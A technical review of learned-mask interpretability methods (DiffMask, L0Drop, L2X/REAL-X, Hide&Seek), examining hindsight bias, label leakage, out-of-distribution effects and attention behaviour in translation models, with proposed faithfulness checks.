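Suppose a trained model f reads a sentence x and outputs a set of probabilities y. DiffMask runs the sentence through f once and records the hidden states, which are the vectors at every position after every layer. A small network reads the hidden states up to some layer ℓ and gives each token a mask value zᵢ. The method then replaces the masked tokens and runs f again on

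x̂ᵢ = zᵢxᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)b.

Here b is the baseline vector, which is also learned during training and is shared by all tokens in all sentences. If the new output ŷ is close to y, the model didn't need the masked tokens to produce that output.

Each layer up to ℓ has its own small classifier, and any one of these classifiers can mask a token. The set of unmasked tokens can therefore only shrink as ℓ increases. The layer at which a token is first masked indicates how much of the model's computation is needed before the token can be identified as dispensable from the hidden states.

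Training changes only b and the weights φ of the small network. It looks for the smallest set of tokens that keeps the output within a margin m:

minimise Σₓ L₀(φ, b | x) over φ and b, subject to D[y ‖ ŷ] ≤ m for every x.

L₀ counts the tokens that stay unmasked, and the divergence D measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. Constraints like this are generally intractable for neural networks, so De Cao and colleagues optimise the Lagrangian form, which turns the constraint into a cost:

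max over λ ≥ 0, min over φ and b, of Σₓ [L₀(φ, b | x) + λ(D[y ‖ ŷ] − m)].

The multiplier λ sets how heavily training penalises a change in the output. When the divergence exceeds the margin, λ rises until keeping more tokens lowers the total loss. When the divergence is below the margin, λ falls and the mask can close further. The researcher using DiffMask therefore decides how much change is acceptable, and training adjusts the penalty to fit. In L0Drop, λ is a fixed penalty on open gates, and the researcher finds out afterwards how much quality was lost.

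The margin allows the model's output to change by a fairly large amount. For sentiment classification the margin was 0.5, so if the original model was certain of a label, the masked model could give that label a probability as low as 0.61. In question answering the margin was 1, so the probability could fall to 0.37. The Lagrangian also uses a single λ for the whole dataset, so it controls the average divergence, and a few sentences can exceed the margin.

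A second version of DiffMask masks hidden states instead of tokens. It replaces some states at layer ℓ with a baseline vector for that layer and recomputes everything after that layer. The classifier at each layer uses only the states at that layer. If this version were applied to the last encoder layer of a translation model, it would be very close to L0Drop with the model frozen.

| | L0Drop | DiffMask for hidden states |
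|---|---|---|
| What training changes | Encoder, decoder and gates | Mask predictor and baseline vector |
| What the output has to match | The reference translation | The original model's output |
| What replaces a closed state | Zeros | A learned vector |
| What limits the pruning | A fixed penalty per open gate | A limit on the change in output |

The second row matters when the model makes mistakes, which are often what someone wants to explain. If the ordinary Transformer drops "nicht", L0Drop's training favours gates and weights that put it back, while DiffMask favours a mask that reproduces the error.

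### Hindsight bias

Searching separately on each input for the smallest set of tokens that preserves the output would remove the need for the small network, but it would introduce hindsight bias, because the search uses that output to choose the mask. In the digit-counting example, such a search keeps a single 8, although the model counted every 8 and 1.

DiffMask makes this harder in two ways. A single small network predicts the masks for the whole training set, so it can't tailor a mask to one string. And at each layer, it can use only what the model has computed up to that point. If the state at an 8 contains no information about the other digits, it can't be used to determine whether the 8s are in the majority, so the only safe choice is to keep every 8.

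De Cao and colleagues tested this on a network whose workings they could establish independently. The network takes up to ten digits and a query that names two of them. Its first layer combines each digit with the query, separately from the other digits, and reduces the result to two numbers. A recurrent network then processes these pairs from left to right and outputs the answer. When they plotted the pairs, a straight line separated the digits in the query from all others. The first layer therefore marks the relevant digits, and the recurrent network must do the counting. A correct attribution gives equal credit to every state at a queried digit and none to the rest.

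The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each method's attributions and this ground truth. The divergence is 0 for identical attributions and 0.69 for attributions with no overlap.

| Method | Divergence from ground truth |
|---|---|
| Exact erasure | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |
| Guan and colleagues' noise method | 0.24 |
| Schulz and colleagues' information bottleneck | 0.18 |
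| DiffMask | 0.00 |

DiffMask's masks for the input digits also matched the order of the computation. At the embedding layer, before the model had combined the digits with the query, DiffMask kept all of them. One layer later, it kept only the 8s and 1s.

The information bottleneck is the most instructive of the competitors because it also leaves the model unchanged. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, designed it for image classifiers. They mix each value inside the network with random noise of the same mean and variance:

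t × signal + (1 − t) × noise.

They then adjust t for each value to let through as little information as possible while the network still predicts the right class. The penalty depends on how much signal remains. By their formula, a value one standard deviation from its mean carries 0 bits when noise replaces it entirely, about 0.6 bits in an equal mix, and about 3.2 bits when the mix is 90% signal. The L0 penalty, by contrast, does not depend on how wide a gate is open.

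Schulz and colleagues' estimate may be too high but never too low, so a region with zero bits is guaranteed to be unnecessary for the prediction. But they warn, "Information from this area might still be used when no noise is added." In the digit task, the network uses the surplus 8s even though they are unnecessary. Freezing the weights doesn't solve this problem, because a model can use a state even if its output would be the same without it.

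The version in the table fits the noise to one input at a time, which can introduce hindsight bias. Schulz and colleagues also trained a second network to predict the noise for any image, much as DiffMask predicts masks. De Cao and colleagues object that this network uses layers later than the one it masks, so the model's answer can influence the mask. DiffMask has the same problem when it uses hidden states from deep layers to predict which input tokens to mask. De Cao and colleagues therefore report those masks layer by layer. The version of DiffMask that masks hidden states avoids the problem. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applies the noise method to text models.

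### What DiffMask found in BERT

The main experiments used BERT, fine-tuned for two tasks. On sentiment classification, the 12-layer version had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 37.9% without masking. It scored 38.3% with 46.3% of the input tokens masked and 38.9% with 67.6% of the hidden states masked. Masking therefore did not lower F1, but it must have changed some predicted labels, because the scores differ.

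The masks were also stable. Over five runs with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the attribution scores, which range from 0 to 1, was 0.05 for inputs and 0.03 for hidden states. The result of a single run is therefore unlikely to be an accident of its seed, although all five runs could share the same mistake.

BERT adds a marker at the start of every input and a separator at the end. DiffMask could drop both as inputs, but their hidden states were the most important of all. The start marker is easy to explain, because the sentiment classifier reads only its final state. DiffMask gave that state the highest score in 99% of cases, compared with 71% for the information bottleneck. De Cao and colleagues suggest that self-attention gathers information from the sentence at the separator. The separator shows the difference between input reliance and state reliance in a real model,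 since it contributes almost nothing as an input but BERT stores a lot at its position.

Determiners, pronouns and punctuation could also be dropped from the input for sentiment, while adjectives and nouns mostly had to be kept. For question answering, De Cao and colleagues used a 24-layer BERT that selects a span of a passage as its answer. Punctuation was the most important type of token here and usually stayed unmasked past the 17th layer, presumably because it marks where sentences end. Conjunctions and prepositions were masked in the first layers. Even with more than 95% of the tokens masked at deep layers, the model almost always kept its original answer more than 90% of the time.

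In one example, the question is where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl. The passage names Stanford University, where they practised, and the Santa Clara Marriott, where they stayed. Exact search keeps only the answer and discards even the question, because a model given only "Stanford University" has nothing else to select. DiffMask keeps the question, the word "practice" and the competing names in the early layers, and the Marriott becomes dispensable only after 13 to 16 layers. When BERT chose a wrong answer, DiffMask kept the correct one about 60% of the time, which suggests that the model still treated it as a candidate.

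### How far the digit task generalises

The perfect score on the digit task depends on a first layer that processes each digit separately, and translation encoders have no such layer. De Cao and colleagues designed it this way so that counting could not begin before the states they masked, which made the ground truth easier to define. But it also means that the state at one 8 contains no information about the other 8s.

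A translation encoder's final states have been through six rounds of self-attention, so the state at "did" may well encode that "yesterday" is also in the sentence. A mask predictor trained to prune could learn to drop "did" whenever "yesterday" is present, even if the decoder normally uses both. Hindsight bias would then return despite the shared predictor. It is unknown how well DiffMask resists this bias when the states are so mixed.

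The mask predictor is also a trained network and can fail to find a good mask, so a masked state is better evidence than a kept one. Anyone can check a masked state by running the model without it and seeing whether the output holds. The model may need a kept state, but training may also have missed a way to do without it. De Cao and colleagues compared learned gates with exact search on a small sentiment model, for sentences of up to 25 words. To match the search, they fitted the gates to each sentence separately. The gates found a smallest possible mask for only 33% of the sentences, though REINFORCE did so for just 9%.

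When De Cao and colleagues fitted the hidden-state masks to a single sentence, the method masked every state at every layer, because the learned baseline vector had come to produce the right label by itself. Sharing one baseline across the dataset prevents this, since one vector can't supply a different answer for each sentence. The failure still shows that a mask's result depends on what replaces the masked states.

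Finally, sentiment classification and span selection require a single decision, whereas a translation model chooses from a vocabulary of tens of thousands for every output token. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) comes a little closer to generation. It freezes a language model and looks for the fewest neurons that must change for the model to prefer, for instance, the correct form of a verb over an incorrect one. But it masks neurons and examines one predicted word at a time, so it doesn't show which source positions a whole translation needs.

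### A frozen-model test for translation

The easiest test would apply L0Drop's gates to the model L0Drop started from. Zhang and colleagues used the learned gates to sort the encoder states of their ordinary Transformer, so that they could compare self-attention at kept and pruned positions. They therefore had a mask for the ordinary model on every test sentence. They don't report how applying that mask affects its translations, although translating the whole English-German test set takes only about a minute.

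One way to test this is to score the ordinary model under the learned mask and under random masks of the same size. If its score stays near the retrained model's 27 BLEU under the learned mask but falls far below that under random ones, the original model already had little need for the states L0Drop removed, and L0Drop only identified them. If the score collapses under both, retraining mostly explains why the retrained model can do without those states. The ordinary model might also perform well under both, much as the largest Whisper model did on clean speech with every second state removed.

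A collapse would be ambiguous, because the ordinary decoder never received rows of zeros in training. The experimenter should repeat the test with other replacements, such as the average encoder state or a learned baseline. If the translations recover, the zeros caused the collapse.

A fuller test would fit a new mask to the frozen model, as DiffMask does. The following version is a proposal. Let pₜ be the frozen model's probabilities for output token t when the decoder reads all the encoder states, and p̂ₜ its probabilities when it reads the masked ones. The objective is then to

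minimise the expected number of open states, subject to maxₜ D[pₜ ‖ p̂ₜ] ≤ m for every source sentence.

Taking the maximum divergence over output tokens is stricter than taking the average, and it catches masks that change a single important token. Suppose that masking one state cuts the probability of "nicht" from nearly 1 to 0.14, a divergence of about 2, and does not affect the other eleven tokens of a twelve-token translation. The average divergence is 0.17, within the margin of 0.5 that De Cao and colleagues used for sentiment, so the mask would pass even though the translation lost its negation.

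Both sets of probabilities should be computed given the same preceding words, taken from the frozen model's own translation. Otherwise one early change in wording would make all later comparisons meaningless. But those words also help the masked model. After "Gestern hat sie den Untermietvertrag nicht", a decoder can probably guess "unterschrieben" without any state from the source. The masked model should therefore also translate each sentence from scratch, so that errors can build up.

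The predictor should take only the encoder states as input. If it also had the finished translation, its masks could depend on words the model had not yet produced. L0Drop's single vector w would be a natural first choice for the predictor, because the frozen masks would then differ from the original gates only in how they were trained. A later version could predict a new mask at each output step from the decoder's current state, which would show which encoder states "nicht" depends on.

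### The nearest existing experiments

No published work appears to have run either test on a text translation model, though several experiments cover parts of them.

Some papers withhold information from a trained translation model, but none of them removes one encoder state at a time for a whole translation. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) alters the decoder's attention for one output token at a time. The model did much worse when the decoder could attend only to the last encoder state than under the other alterations. The paper suggests that this is because training with attention spreads the source information over many states. *DecoderLens* (2023) lets the decoder of a 600-million-parameter translation model read the states from earlier encoder layers, so it compares layers rather than positions. *Where does In-context Translation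 Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) uses decoder-only models and blocks attention to the entire input from a given layer onwards. For two of the models, GPT-Neo and Llama, translation never fully recovered, however late the block began.

Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, do work position by position, but on input tokens. For each word a translation model outputs, they look for the smallest set of source and target tokens that still makes that word the most likely one. They start with no tokens and keep adding whichever one raises the word's probability most. An unchanged model often predicts poorly from such fragments, so they first fine-tune the model on texts with randomly missing words. Their explanation therefore applies to a slightly different model, so under the third reading it doesn't explain the original one.

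The fine-tuning doesn't remove hindsight bias either. In one of Vafa and colleagues' test tasks, the model predicts whether 17 random binary digits contain more 0s or more 1s. A model that handles missing digits perfectly and is given only one digit, a 1, should put the chance of a majority of 1s at about 60%. That already makes "1" the most likely answer, so the single digit counts as a complete explanation.

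The best template for a translation test may come from image generation. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) left several text-to-image models unchanged and replaced selected encoder states with those of an empty prompt. Their main results are for a model whose text encoder, like a translation encoder, attends in both directions. To find where this encoder stores a word's meaning, they generated images from one state at a time and used a second model to check what the images showed. "Pelican", for example, was split into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the state at "lic" was enough to produce a pelican. In 89% of cases at least one state was enough for the whole word or phrase, and usually only one or two were.

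Kaplan and colleagues then removed all the insufficient states from each prompt at once. Images that had matched the prompt still did so at least 98% of the time, and the overall failure rate fell from 16.5% to 13%. They also trained a single linear layer to predict from a state whether it was redundant, and it was right 83% of the time. L0Drop's gates also use a linear score. The image model's states contained this information although nobody had trained the encoder to supply it, so an ordinary translation encoder's states might contain it too. Translation is a harder case, however, because it has to account for function words, most of which can be ignored when generating a picture.

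The closest experiment is on speech. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) masked the encoder states of trained models that transcribe speech or translate it between English and Italian. They made 20,000 random masks for each recording, and in each mask, each state had a 70% chance of being set to zero. They measured how much each mask changed the probabilities for every output token, then combined the results into a score for each pair of state and token. Unlike L0Drop, this method links states to individual output words, and it doesn't require training a mask predictor.

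Random masks also handle redundancy better. Under Papi and colleagues' scheme, when the state at "yesterday" is missing, the state at "did" is missing too in 70% of cases, so both can receive credit for the past tense. However, the decoder always works with most of its input missing, and the scores don't identify a set of states sufficient for the translation. The method is also slow. The 1,130 recordings in the English test set require 22.6 million masks, and computing the explanations for the smallest model took about 27 hours on one graphics processor.

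## Whether a learned mask can be trusted as an explanation

Anyone who reads a mask as an explanation assumes that the output came from what the mask keeps, and that the model responded sensibly to the removal of the rest. Both assumptions can fail, even when a researcher freezes the model and fits the mask afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, where the right explanation is easier to establish.

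### A classifier that loses the words it drops

A method closely related to L0Drop prevents rerouting by design. In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) trained two networks together. A selector reads the whole text and computes a gate for each word, and a classifier predicts a label from the words that remain. The gates multiply word embeddings, which represent words before the classifier adds any context. If the gate at "not" closes, the classifier can't recover the negation from the vector for "good", though an L0Drop decoder might.

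Bastings and colleagues stretch and clip their gates as L0Drop does, but start from the Kumaraswamy distribution instead. They also set a target share of words to keep, and training adjusts the penalty until the selector keeps that share.

The method was tested on beer reviews that rate look, smell and palate separately. In a test set, people had marked the sentences relevant to each rating. When the selector kept 13% of the words to predict the rating for look, 98.1% of the kept words came from the marked sentences. With 7% kept, the figures were 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate. Keeping the same share of words by attention weight gave 80.6% for look, 88.4% for smell and 65.3% for palate.

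In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, agreement with human markings shows that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful. The selector takes the entire review as input, so it could in principle predict the rating itself and then choose words that signal it to the classifier. The classifier could even predict the rating from the positions of the dropped words, because those words remain in its input as rows of zeros.

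### How a mask can contain the answer

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that training a selector and a predictor together can reward this. Suppose the pair must decide whether a review calls a beer's smell good or bad, half the reviews call it good, and each word kept adds 0.3 to the loss.

| Strategy | Good smell | Bad smell | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
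| Keep the evidence | "wonderful" | "stale" | 0.30 |
| Use the mask as a code | First word of the review | Nothing | 0.15 |

Both strategies can predict the label perfectly, but the code keeps fewer words. Training therefore favours a mask that keeps an uninformative first word for good reviews and no words for bad ones.

Jethani and colleagues consider the case where the input fully determines the label. If there are at least as many input features as possible labels, the best solution keeps at most one feature per input, because that feature's position is enough to identify the label.

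L2X, an earlier method that trains the selector and classifier together, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel out of 784. One pixel's value can't distinguish ten digits, so the selector must have identified the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position.

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate classifier, EVAL-X, on images with randomly masked pixels. Each pixel had a 50% chance of being kept, whatever the digit, so the pattern of gaps contained no information about the label and EVAL-X had to learn from pixel values. Given the pixels L2X had selected, EVAL-X was right only 11.4% of the time, about as often as a random guess.

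The same thing happened on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X reached 75.0% accuracy with its own predictor, but EVAL-X reached only 54.0% on the same selections.

ROAR, an earlier evaluation method, trains a new classifier on the masked images. This would not have exposed the problem, because the new classifier can learn the same code.

Jethani and colleagues' explanation method, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random masks, as EVAL-X does. The predictor therefore can't learn the selector's code, so the selector has to choose features that help prediction without it. On the digits, REAL-X reached 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X. It kept more of each image than L2X, which kept a single pixel, but the pixels it kept were informative.

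### Features that determine what else matters

A mask can also omit an important feature while keeping other useful ones. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate sales below 20°C, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea sales otherwise. Temperature matters every day because it determines which sales figures to use. The paper calls such a feature a switch.

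A selector can drop the temperature on all warm days, and the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means warm weather. This lowers the penalty without making predictions worse. Jethani and colleagues had already proved something similar for cases where each branch uses a distinct set of features, since the predictor can then infer the branch from the features that remain. Ellinson and colleagues showed that the problem can arise without distinct sets. A selector can omit a switch at least as often as its most common setting occurs, without any loss of accuracy. For example, if half the days are warm, it can omit the temperature on half of all days.

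One test used synthetic data with eleven random features, in which the sign of the eleventh determined which of two formulas produced the label. The jointly trained methods INVASE and L2X marked the eleventh feature as important in only about 51% and 58% of cases, respectively, while REAL-X did so every time. INVASE missed almost no other important features. When this omission was corrected by hand, the share of important features it found rose from 83–90% to at least 99.8%.

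The theorem doesn't limit omissions, however. When the features were slightly correlated, INVASE marked the switch as important in only 6% of cases, averaged over three runs.

Ellinson and colleagues' method, Hide&Seek, replaces each dropped value with a random draw from that feature's distribution instead of a fixed value such as zero. A dropped temperature then looks like an ordinary one, so the predictor has no obvious sign of which values are missing. In the median run, the method found the switch every time, even though the selector and predictor were still trained together.

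Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if the mask is strictly on or off and the replacement fits the features that remain. But they treat the set of dropped features as fixed, whereas a selector chooses that set based on the input. They acknowledge this problem for a more elaborate way of drawing replacements, but it seems to affect their general argument too.

Suppose the selector drops the temperature only on warm days, half of all days are warm, and the replacement is warm half the time. A warm reading then always means a warm day, because cold days keep their real temperature. But a third of cold readings also come from warm days. Some information still leaks, but the predictor misjudges the weather on a quarter of all days. The code therefore reduces accuracy, which it didn't do when dropped values were replaced with zeros.

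### How far leakage carries over to L0Drop

L0Drop meets the conditions for leakage. The encoder reads the whole sentence before the gates open or close, the gates and decoder are trained together, and every state whose gate closes becomes the same row of zeros. The decoder also receives a count of those rows.

The single-pixel result doesn't apply directly to translation, because the decoder has to produce a whole sentence rather than one of ten labels. A mask's pattern contains too little information to specify a translation, but it could still convey individual facts.

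A closed gate could itself convey the information in the state it withholds. Articles are a plausible example. If the gates close at "the" and stay open at "a", the decoder can learn to translate a gap before "sublease" as "den" rather than "einen".

But L0Drop's encoder, unlike the classifiers of Bastings and colleagues, can reroute the article's information to the state at "sublease" and close the article's gate every time. At λ = 0.3, keeping every article's state open adds a penalty of 0.3 per article. If half of the articles are definite, signalling definiteness through the gate reduces the average penalty to 0.15, while rerouting reduces it to 0. Rerouting therefore incurs a lower penalty than leakage wherever a kept state has room for the information. So leakage is probably a minor problem in L0Drop, though no experiment has measured it.

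This doesn't make the mask a better explanation. In L2X the hidden information is in the position of the kept pixel, and in L0Drop it would be in the content of the kept state. An encoder could even determine much of the translation before the decoder reads anything.

A version of EVAL-X could distinguish leakage from rerouting. A researcher would freeze the gated model's encoder and train a new decoder on its states, closing gates at random. Training on random gaps would not teach this decoder to treat their pattern as a signal, but it could still use anything the encoder had stored in the open states. If it translated about as well as the original decoder under the learned masks, the pattern would contain little that mattered for translation. If it did much worse, the cause could be leakage, or the new decoder could be weaker in general because it had to learn to handle many more masks.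 Comparing both decoders with all gates open would show how much weaker it is.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A frozen decoder can't learn a code, so fitting a mask to an unchanged model prevents most leakage. But the decoder has never received a sentence with missing states, so its training didn't determine how it should respond to one.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that explanations are misleading when they rely on inputs unlike the model's training data. Their example is a BERT model that learns to classify the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction by erasure, a researcher replaces the word with BERT's mask token and measures how much the output changes. The mask token never occurred in the sentiment training data, so the model's response to it depends largely on its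 earlier training, random starting weights and settings. The explanation then partly reflects these factors, although people expect it to reflect what the model learned about the word.

Hooker and colleagues had objected in 2019 that accuracy might fall because the masked input is strange rather than because information is missing. Hase and colleagues reply that, for a single trained model, replacing part of the input is clearly what changed the prediction. They object instead that the size of the change may have little to do with what the model learned from its data.

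Counterfactual Training is meant to make masked inputs familiar to the model. Every training batch also includes a second copy of each text, with the same label, in which only 5% to 50% of the tokens remain. These tokens are chosen at random, so the masks themselves can't reveal the label. The method raised accuracy on texts with randomly removed tokens by up to 22.9 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

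Counterfactual Training also changed the scores that researchers use to judge explanations. An experiment on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, searched at random for small sets of tokens that preserved the model's confidence in its answer. Ordinary models were 1.5 points more confident with the best sets than with the complete text, but models given Counterfactual Training were 15.4 points less confident. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a set that pushes a model's confidence to an extreme.

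The same applies to any mask fitted to a frozen model, because training a mask is also a search for small sets that preserve the output. The search may find the states the model normally uses, or a combination that happens to produce the right output when the decoder receives inputs unlike those it saw in training. DiffMask's shared predictor makes the mask less likely to rely on quirks of single sentences, but it could still rely on a quirk that occurs across the dataset.

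### Training with gates creates a different model

L0Drop avoids much of this problem. During 50,000 steps of fine-tuning, the decoder learns to handle the rows of zeros that closed gates produce. But fine-tuning also changes the model's weights, so the mask explains the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

Hase and colleagues make a similar objection to EVAL-X. A separate evaluator may use features differently from the model that performs the task, so its scores may not indicate whether an explanation is faithful to that model. Their own method also produces a different model through retraining, but they recommend using that model for the task as well.

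The same defence works for L0Drop. If someone uses the gated model to translate, the mask explains the model they are using. A mismatch arises only when they use its masks to explain the ordinary Transformer.

L0Drop trains its decoder only on the masks that its own gates produce, while Counterfactual Training uses random ones. If a researcher masks different states in the trained L0Drop model, the translation may fail because those states were essential, or because the decoder was not trained on that kind of mask.

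Unfamiliar text can distort faithfulness scores even when the masking method stays the same. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) explained the predictions of BERT models on reviews from sources the models had not trained on. The scores often improved, although they had expected the explanations to become less faithful. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, the attribution method DeepLift scored 0.16 for comprehensiveness on Yelp, 0.21 on short sentences from film reviews and 0.23 on complete film reviews.

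A random choice of words scored 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19 on the same three datasets. DeepLift therefore beat random choice by 0.04 each time, and the apparent improvement came entirely from the model being more sensitive to losing any words. In another comparison, random choice scored 0.27, which matched or beat three of the five attribution methods. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting an explanation on unfamiliar text only if it scores better than a random one.

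### What it means to remove a state

The result of closing a gate also depends on what takes the place of the missing state. Hase and colleagues compared five replacements for input tokens in BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa:

- the model's special mask token;
- a zero vector in place of the token's embedding;
- deletion of the token from the text;
- a block on attention to the token's position;
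- an average of the model's predictions over words that a language model considers plausible in the gap.

For models without Counterfactual Training, using the mask token and blocking attention preserved accuracy best. In classifying the sentiment of film reviews, BERT was up to 10.45 points less accurate with zeroing than with the mask token. Deleting tokens left RoBERTa up to 4.72 points less accurate than blocking attention to them. Averaging over plausible words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. All of these comparisons removed the same tokens, so the differences come from how they were removed. Counterfactual Training almost eliminated these differences, which suggests that the choice of removal method matters most for frozen models.

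*CAR* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains one way in which removal does additional damage in language models that read an image as hundreds of visual tokens alongside the text. A single softmax divides attention between the image and the text, so removing 90% of the visual tokens gives the text a larger share. In the layers that normally attend to the image most, the image's share fell to between 51% and 64% of its original value, however the surviving tokens were chosen, including at random.

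Jiang and colleagues separate this effect from the loss of content. Let O be an attention head's output before pruning and O′ its output afterwards. Let σ and σ′ be the image's share of the attention before and after. Then

O′ − O = σ(v̄_kept − v̄_image) + (σ′ − σ)(v̄_kept − v̄_text),

where each v̄ is an average of value vectors, weighted by attention, over the kept visual tokens, the whole image or the text. The first term is the lost content. It is zero if the kept tokens have the same average as the whole image. The second term is the shift in attention from image to text, and it can be large even when no content is missing.

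A simple way to address the second term is to add log(N/k) to the attention scores of the remaining visual tokens, where k of the original N are kept. This multiplies their weights by N/k before normalisation. If one token in ten is kept, for example, the weight of each remaining token is multiplied by ten.

Jiang and colleagues measured how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B could locate a described object. Accuracy was 85.5% with all visual tokens and 18.8% with a random 9.9% of them. Correcting the shift in attention raised the second figure to 38.6% without restoring any tokens, so the shift caused about 30% of the loss. Blaming the whole loss on the missing tokens would overstate their importance. On questions about images, however, the correction raised accuracy with random tokens only from 64.2% to 64.5%.

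Without the correction, the best published pruning method located objects 22.8% of the time, only four percentage points more than random selection, and three methods did worse than random.

### The same split in a translation model

In an encoder-decoder model, cross-attention covers only the source, so the weights on the remaining encoder states sum to 1 however many states a researcher deletes. Deletion therefore doesn't shift attention from the source to the target text. If the researcher zeroes states instead, the closed states still receive a share of the attention, which leaves less for the open ones.

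The formula still applies if σ is 1 and the average for the text is a zero vector:

r′ − r = (v̄_open − v̄_all) + (σ′ − 1)v̄_open.

r is a cross-attention head's output before masking, r′ is its output afterwards, and σ′ is the share of attention that the open states receive. In the earlier example with four of six states closed, the closed states, which were set to zero, still received 28% of the attention. The head's output would therefore have been 28% shorter even if the two open states had reproduced the original mixture perfectly. L0Drop's decoder can learn to compensate for this, but an ordinary decoder has not been trained with masked states.

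Deletion removes the second term, but it can distort the first. Suppose a head gives 97% of its attention to the state at "not" and divides the other 3% among nine other states. Deleting the state at "not" makes the other weights 33 times as large, so the head's output becomes a mixture of states that had contributed very little. Zeroing the whole state can do nearly the same, because its score falls to 0 and the other states gain attention. A gentler option is to compute the attention weights as usual and set only the value at "not" to zero, which removes only that state's contribution to the head's output.

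| Replacement for a closed state | Attention to its position | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | A share that depends on the other scores | The head's output shrinks |
| Deletion | None | Weights on other states grow, sometimes enormously |
| Original weight with a zero value | Unchanged in that layer | The decoder has never received such an output |
| Learned vector | Depends on the query | The vector supplies part of the answer |
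| State from another sentence | Depends on the query | The decoder translates content that isn't in the source |

De Cao and colleagues ran into the risk in the fourth row when they fitted DiffMask to a single sentence. The remedy in the last row is adapted from Hide&Seek. This remedy works best when features are independent, but encoder states from the same sentence share a lot of context, so a decoder could probably recognise a state taken from elsewhere.

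None of these replacements is neutral. If two replacements with different flaws, such as zeroing and deletion, both preserve the translation, it is reasonable to conclude that the model can do without the state's content. If only one does, the result depends partly on which replacement was used.

### Checks before trusting a mask

Four checks would address most of these problems for a translation model with learned gates.

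- **Delete source words.** Remove words whose gates are closed from the input, run the encoder again and compare the translations. Then do the same with an equal number of words of the same type whose gates are open. If both deletions change the translation equally often, the mask is no guide to which words matter.
- **Compare with random masks at the same sparsity.** The learned mask should preserve the translation better than a random one. For a fair comparison in a retrained model, train a second model with random masks, because the decoder of the first has practised only on its own.
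- **Repeat the training with several seeds and values of λ.** Two unrelated masks that each close 46.7% of the states agree at about 50% of positions by chance. Real agreement has to be well above that, preferably within each type of word, since any two runs may prune most punctuation. A higher λ should mostly close additional gates rather than exchange one set of open states for another.
- **Transfer the mask to the original model.** Apply it without changing any weights, once with zeros and once with deletion, because zeros alone can cause a collapse. If the translations survive neither, the mask may still describe the retrained model, but there is no good reason to use it as an explanation of the original.

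## Whether other interpretability methods agree

Another way to check a learned mask is to compare it with methods that don't gate encoder states. Some of these read attention weights or trace credit backwards through the network, while others remove attention heads, neurons or words. If they identified the same source tokens as the gates, the first reading would be more credible. But they measure different things, and their results for punctuation seem to conflict.

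### Heavy attention to nearly empty states

L0Drop closes the gates at punctuation first, but ordinary translation models often put much of their cross-attention on the final punctuation mark and the end-of-sentence marker. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021) investigates why.

They trained six-layer German-English models on 1.9 million sentence pairs and tested them on 508 pairs in which people had marked corresponding words. For each output word, they checked whether the source token with the highest attention weight was the right one. The alignment error rate was 47.7%. In the layer with the best alignments, about 61% of the errors were of types in which the output word was matched to one of the last two source tokens.

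In every cross-attention head, the value vector at the end-of-sentence marker had a length close to zero. A head that attends mostly to this marker therefore takes very little from the source, and the decoder relies mainly on what it has computed from the words already written. All five training runs, each with a different random seed, produced a model with such a position, but in one run it was the final punctuation mark.

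Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested this explanation by adding a small amount of noise to the source embeddings alone, then to the target embeddings alone. The more an output word's probability varied, the more they took the word to depend on the part with the noise. In their main example, "gentlemen" depended heavily on the English already written, and they used gradients to trace this to "ladies". The rare name "Burtone" was split into three tokens. The first depended almost entirely on the source, while the later ones also depended on the tokens before them. Words that depended on the preceding English tended to have high attention to the final tokens.

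The type of output word also matters. The final tokens received more than half of the attention for 49.1% of adpositions (mostly prepositions in English), 24% of nouns, 9.4% of determiners and 4.5% of auxiliary verbs. Determiners and auxiliaries are function words, but their figures are far below the one for nouns, which doesn't fit Ferrando and Costa-jussà's conclusion that function words are more prone to this. The decoder apparently uses the source when choosing between "the" and "a". L0Drop still closes many gates at source articles, which fits the view that the decoder can get information about articles from other positions.

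Attention weights on tokens other than the final ones are still useful for alignment. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà ignored the weights on the final tokens and took the highest of the rest, the alignment error rate fell from 47.7% to 39.3%.

Attention and gates agree better about final punctuation than the raw weights suggest, since deleting a state with near-empty values removes little content. But the model may still depend on that state. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the end-of-sentence marker and 10% to "sign". If a researcher deletes the state at the marker, the weight on "sign" rises to 100%, and the decoder gets ten times as much source content at a step where it normally uses very little. The translation could change, which would count as state reliance, even though the deleted state contained almost nothing.

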